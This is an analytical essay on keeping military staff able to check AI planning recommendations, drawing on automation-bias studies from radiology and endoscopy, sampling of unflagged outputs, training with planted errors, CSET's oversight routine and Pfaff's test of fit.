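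Sánchez cites no trial of whether signing improves anyone's judgment. There is better evidence on whom to name. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers. Experience gave less protection in a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, where wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46% and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 20%.

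The signature should therefore come from someone senior, which makes senior officers a bottleneck. Requiring a senior signature can also create bad incentives. *Fighting with Data*, the US Army War College Press monograph, points out that commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if the Army blames them for what they should have known. If it blames them only for what they could have known, they can use a system's opacity as an excuse.

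### Reviewing only some cases

Sánchez describes the best evidence for letting software direct human attention, a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 participants. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI support, reading work fell by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would have shown what the new method missed, did not become more common.

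A brigade may face an enemy that has learned how its software works and tries to deceive it, a problem hospitals don't have when they use AI to detect tumours. The brigade also can't count on finding out what it missed, whereas hospitals eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed.

Sorting also changes how people treat the cases the software labels safe. During a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), some radiologists began reading all the images tagged "normal" in one batch. In a small British experiment that Sánchez cites, an AI missed certain cancers. Readers found 71% of them unaided, but 39% when they used the AI.

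A headquarters could mix a random sample of unflagged recommendations into the review pile without telling reviewers which they are. In the earlier case, a 97% accurate model marks 100 of 1,000 recommendations as doubtful and leaves six errors among the other 900. A random tenth of those 900 would contain at least one of the six slightly less than half the time, so the sample is a poor way to catch individual mistakes. But if new decoys raise the errors from six to 90, the sample will contain about nine, and the staff will know something has changed.

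The number of doubtful cases that officers must review will grow fastest when the enemy does something new, which is when officers are busiest. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated the planning of a strike in which software lost authority as uncertainty rose. Trust collapsed faster than the controls could gradually reduce the software's authority, and people got the work back abruptly. The simulation had no human participants and used figures that Maathuis and Cools chose, but any headquarters that staffs its review desk for a quiet day faces this problem.

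### Practising with tools that are wrong or switched off

An officer who sees 20 recommendations from a 97% accurate model during training has a 54% chance of seeing no error at all (0.97²⁰). People stop checking a tool that is usually right, so instructors would have to plant mistakes, such as a route over a bridge that can't bear a tank, a task for a battalion without fuel, or a town placed on the wrong bank of a river. On other days they would switch the model off without warning and have the staff finish the order by hand.

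Teaching people about AI in general is probably not enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received a language model's advice with planted errors still reasoned worse than those whose advice had none. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Training people to notice their own mental shortcuts has a mixed record. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) cites one randomised trial in which it reduced diagnostic errors and a study of medical students in which it did not.

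None of this tests repeated practice at spotting planted faults, which seems more promising because trainees quickly learn whether they were right. Kahn and colleagues regard their results from West Point cadets as initial evidence for training, and suggest similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. Any test has to count the good recommendations that trainees reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

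CSET puts training into a wider routine with five parts:

- The commander decides when, where and for what a unit may use a system, and can withdraw it when conditions change. The Navy treats the automatic mode of its close-in defensive guns this way.
- Operators train in the classroom and on the job. Those who support lethal decisions can also face an examination before the unit commander qualifies them.
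- The unit as a whole, not just its software, goes through frequent certification, and shares its performance records with data scientists and test experts.
- A "responsible AI officer", modelled on a unit's safety officer, advises operators and reports problems.
- The military keeps a central, searchable record of incidents and considers publishing some of them.

These are sensible habits from safety work, but CSET offers no experiment showing that they improve decisions. They also take many people's time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, so a two-day qualification for all of them would take 40,000 working days, before anyone repeated it for a new version. In 2026 they recommended putting new decision tools into command centres during real operations, with evaluation teams to help, so that users and engineers learn faster. Users would gain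 experience they can't get in a classroom, but the first lessons might come from mistakes in real operations.

### Pfaff's test of fit

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the Army War College's research department, doubts that a good track record is the right reason to trust a planning model. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Past accuracy is a fair guide to whether software can recognise a truck, but a poor guide to whether it can judge what an enemy commander intends, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed by luck.

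Pfaff would ask instead how well the people, software and data together fit the situation. He divides this fit into three parts. Suppose the enemy at the river, who has always attacked the bridge with tanks by day, starts sending small groups across at night in rubber boats.

| Part of fit | What the staff assesses | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Whether relevant facts appear, clearly and with their uncertainty | Are the boats on the map, or did the software filter them out as fishermen? |
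| Inference | Whether the explanations are plausible, coherent and useful for action | Has anyone compared "scouts", "feint" and "main crossing" with the idle tanks near the bridge? |
| Adaptation | Whether decisions come in time and results change the picture | By morning, has plan A's 70% chance of holding changed, and has anyone asked whether the line is still worth holding? |

The staff would score these in every decision cycle and watch the trend. A reliability record changes much more slowly. If the model had succeeded in 180 of 200 exercises and then failed ten times in a row against the boats, its record would fall only from 90% to 86%.

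A staff that asks about representation might notice the problem on the first night. A staff could also reasonably judge reliability by the last ten results and ignore the other 200, but that requires ten failures.

The greater weakness is that people supply most of the scores. Officers who have decided that the boats are a feint will rate that explanation as plausible. *Fighting with Data* proposes 13 measures, including a standard statistic for how well software detects anomalies, but calculating that statistic requires knowing how many anomalies the software missed. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully judge fit before acting, and he reports no trial. Producing 13 scores every cycle would also be a heavy load for a staff under attack. His questions are useful for prompting officers to stop relying on an old record, but less useful as a replacement for one. An officer from outside the planning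 team should probably ask the questions.

### Checking plans one no longer makes

Each of these remedies depends on officers who can recognise a bad plan, and until now they have learned this by making plans. The only direct evidence of skill loss that Sánchez found comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Before AI entered routine use there, nineteen experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. The comparison covers the three months before and the three months after the change and was not randomised, so a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for military planners.

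The loss would matter because officers check the AI with the same skill they use to judge without it. Berger and colleagues found that people's accuracy without AI strongly predicted their accuracy with it, whether the AI advised them or judged separately. In the table above, two officers who are each right 90% of the time raise accuracy from the model's 97% to 98.5%. If disuse lowers the officers' accuracy to 80%, the same procedure yields 95%, which is worse than the model alone.

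Some checks, such as noticing that a bridge has collapsed, don't depend on planning skill. Junior officers might also learn faster by checking other people's plans than by writing their own. In the five hours the staff college students spent on one mission analysis, they could have checked 15 finished ones for planted faults, at 20 minutes each. This is much less certain to teach them to notice a missing option, such as the fighting withdrawal, because nothing on the page is wrong.

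Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce experts for breaking ties. In a headquarters, captains would make the first judgment unaided, the model would produce its own recommendation, and a colonel or major would settle any disagreements. The captains would keep practising and find out where they went wrong.

Calls for new training are easier to find than new courses. An Atlantic Council report calls for military education that produces "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", and IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. CSET names one existing programme, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's responsible AI training, which qualifies users. The Command and General Staff College and the War College have let students work with models, but only in trials and exercises. The staff college could learn more by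 having every class do the same kind of mission analysis without AI, graded by outsiders who don't know which year the work comes from. If scores fell as students arrived with more years of AI use, the Army would have its first measurement of the loss of skill, and could change the course while those students were still enrolled.
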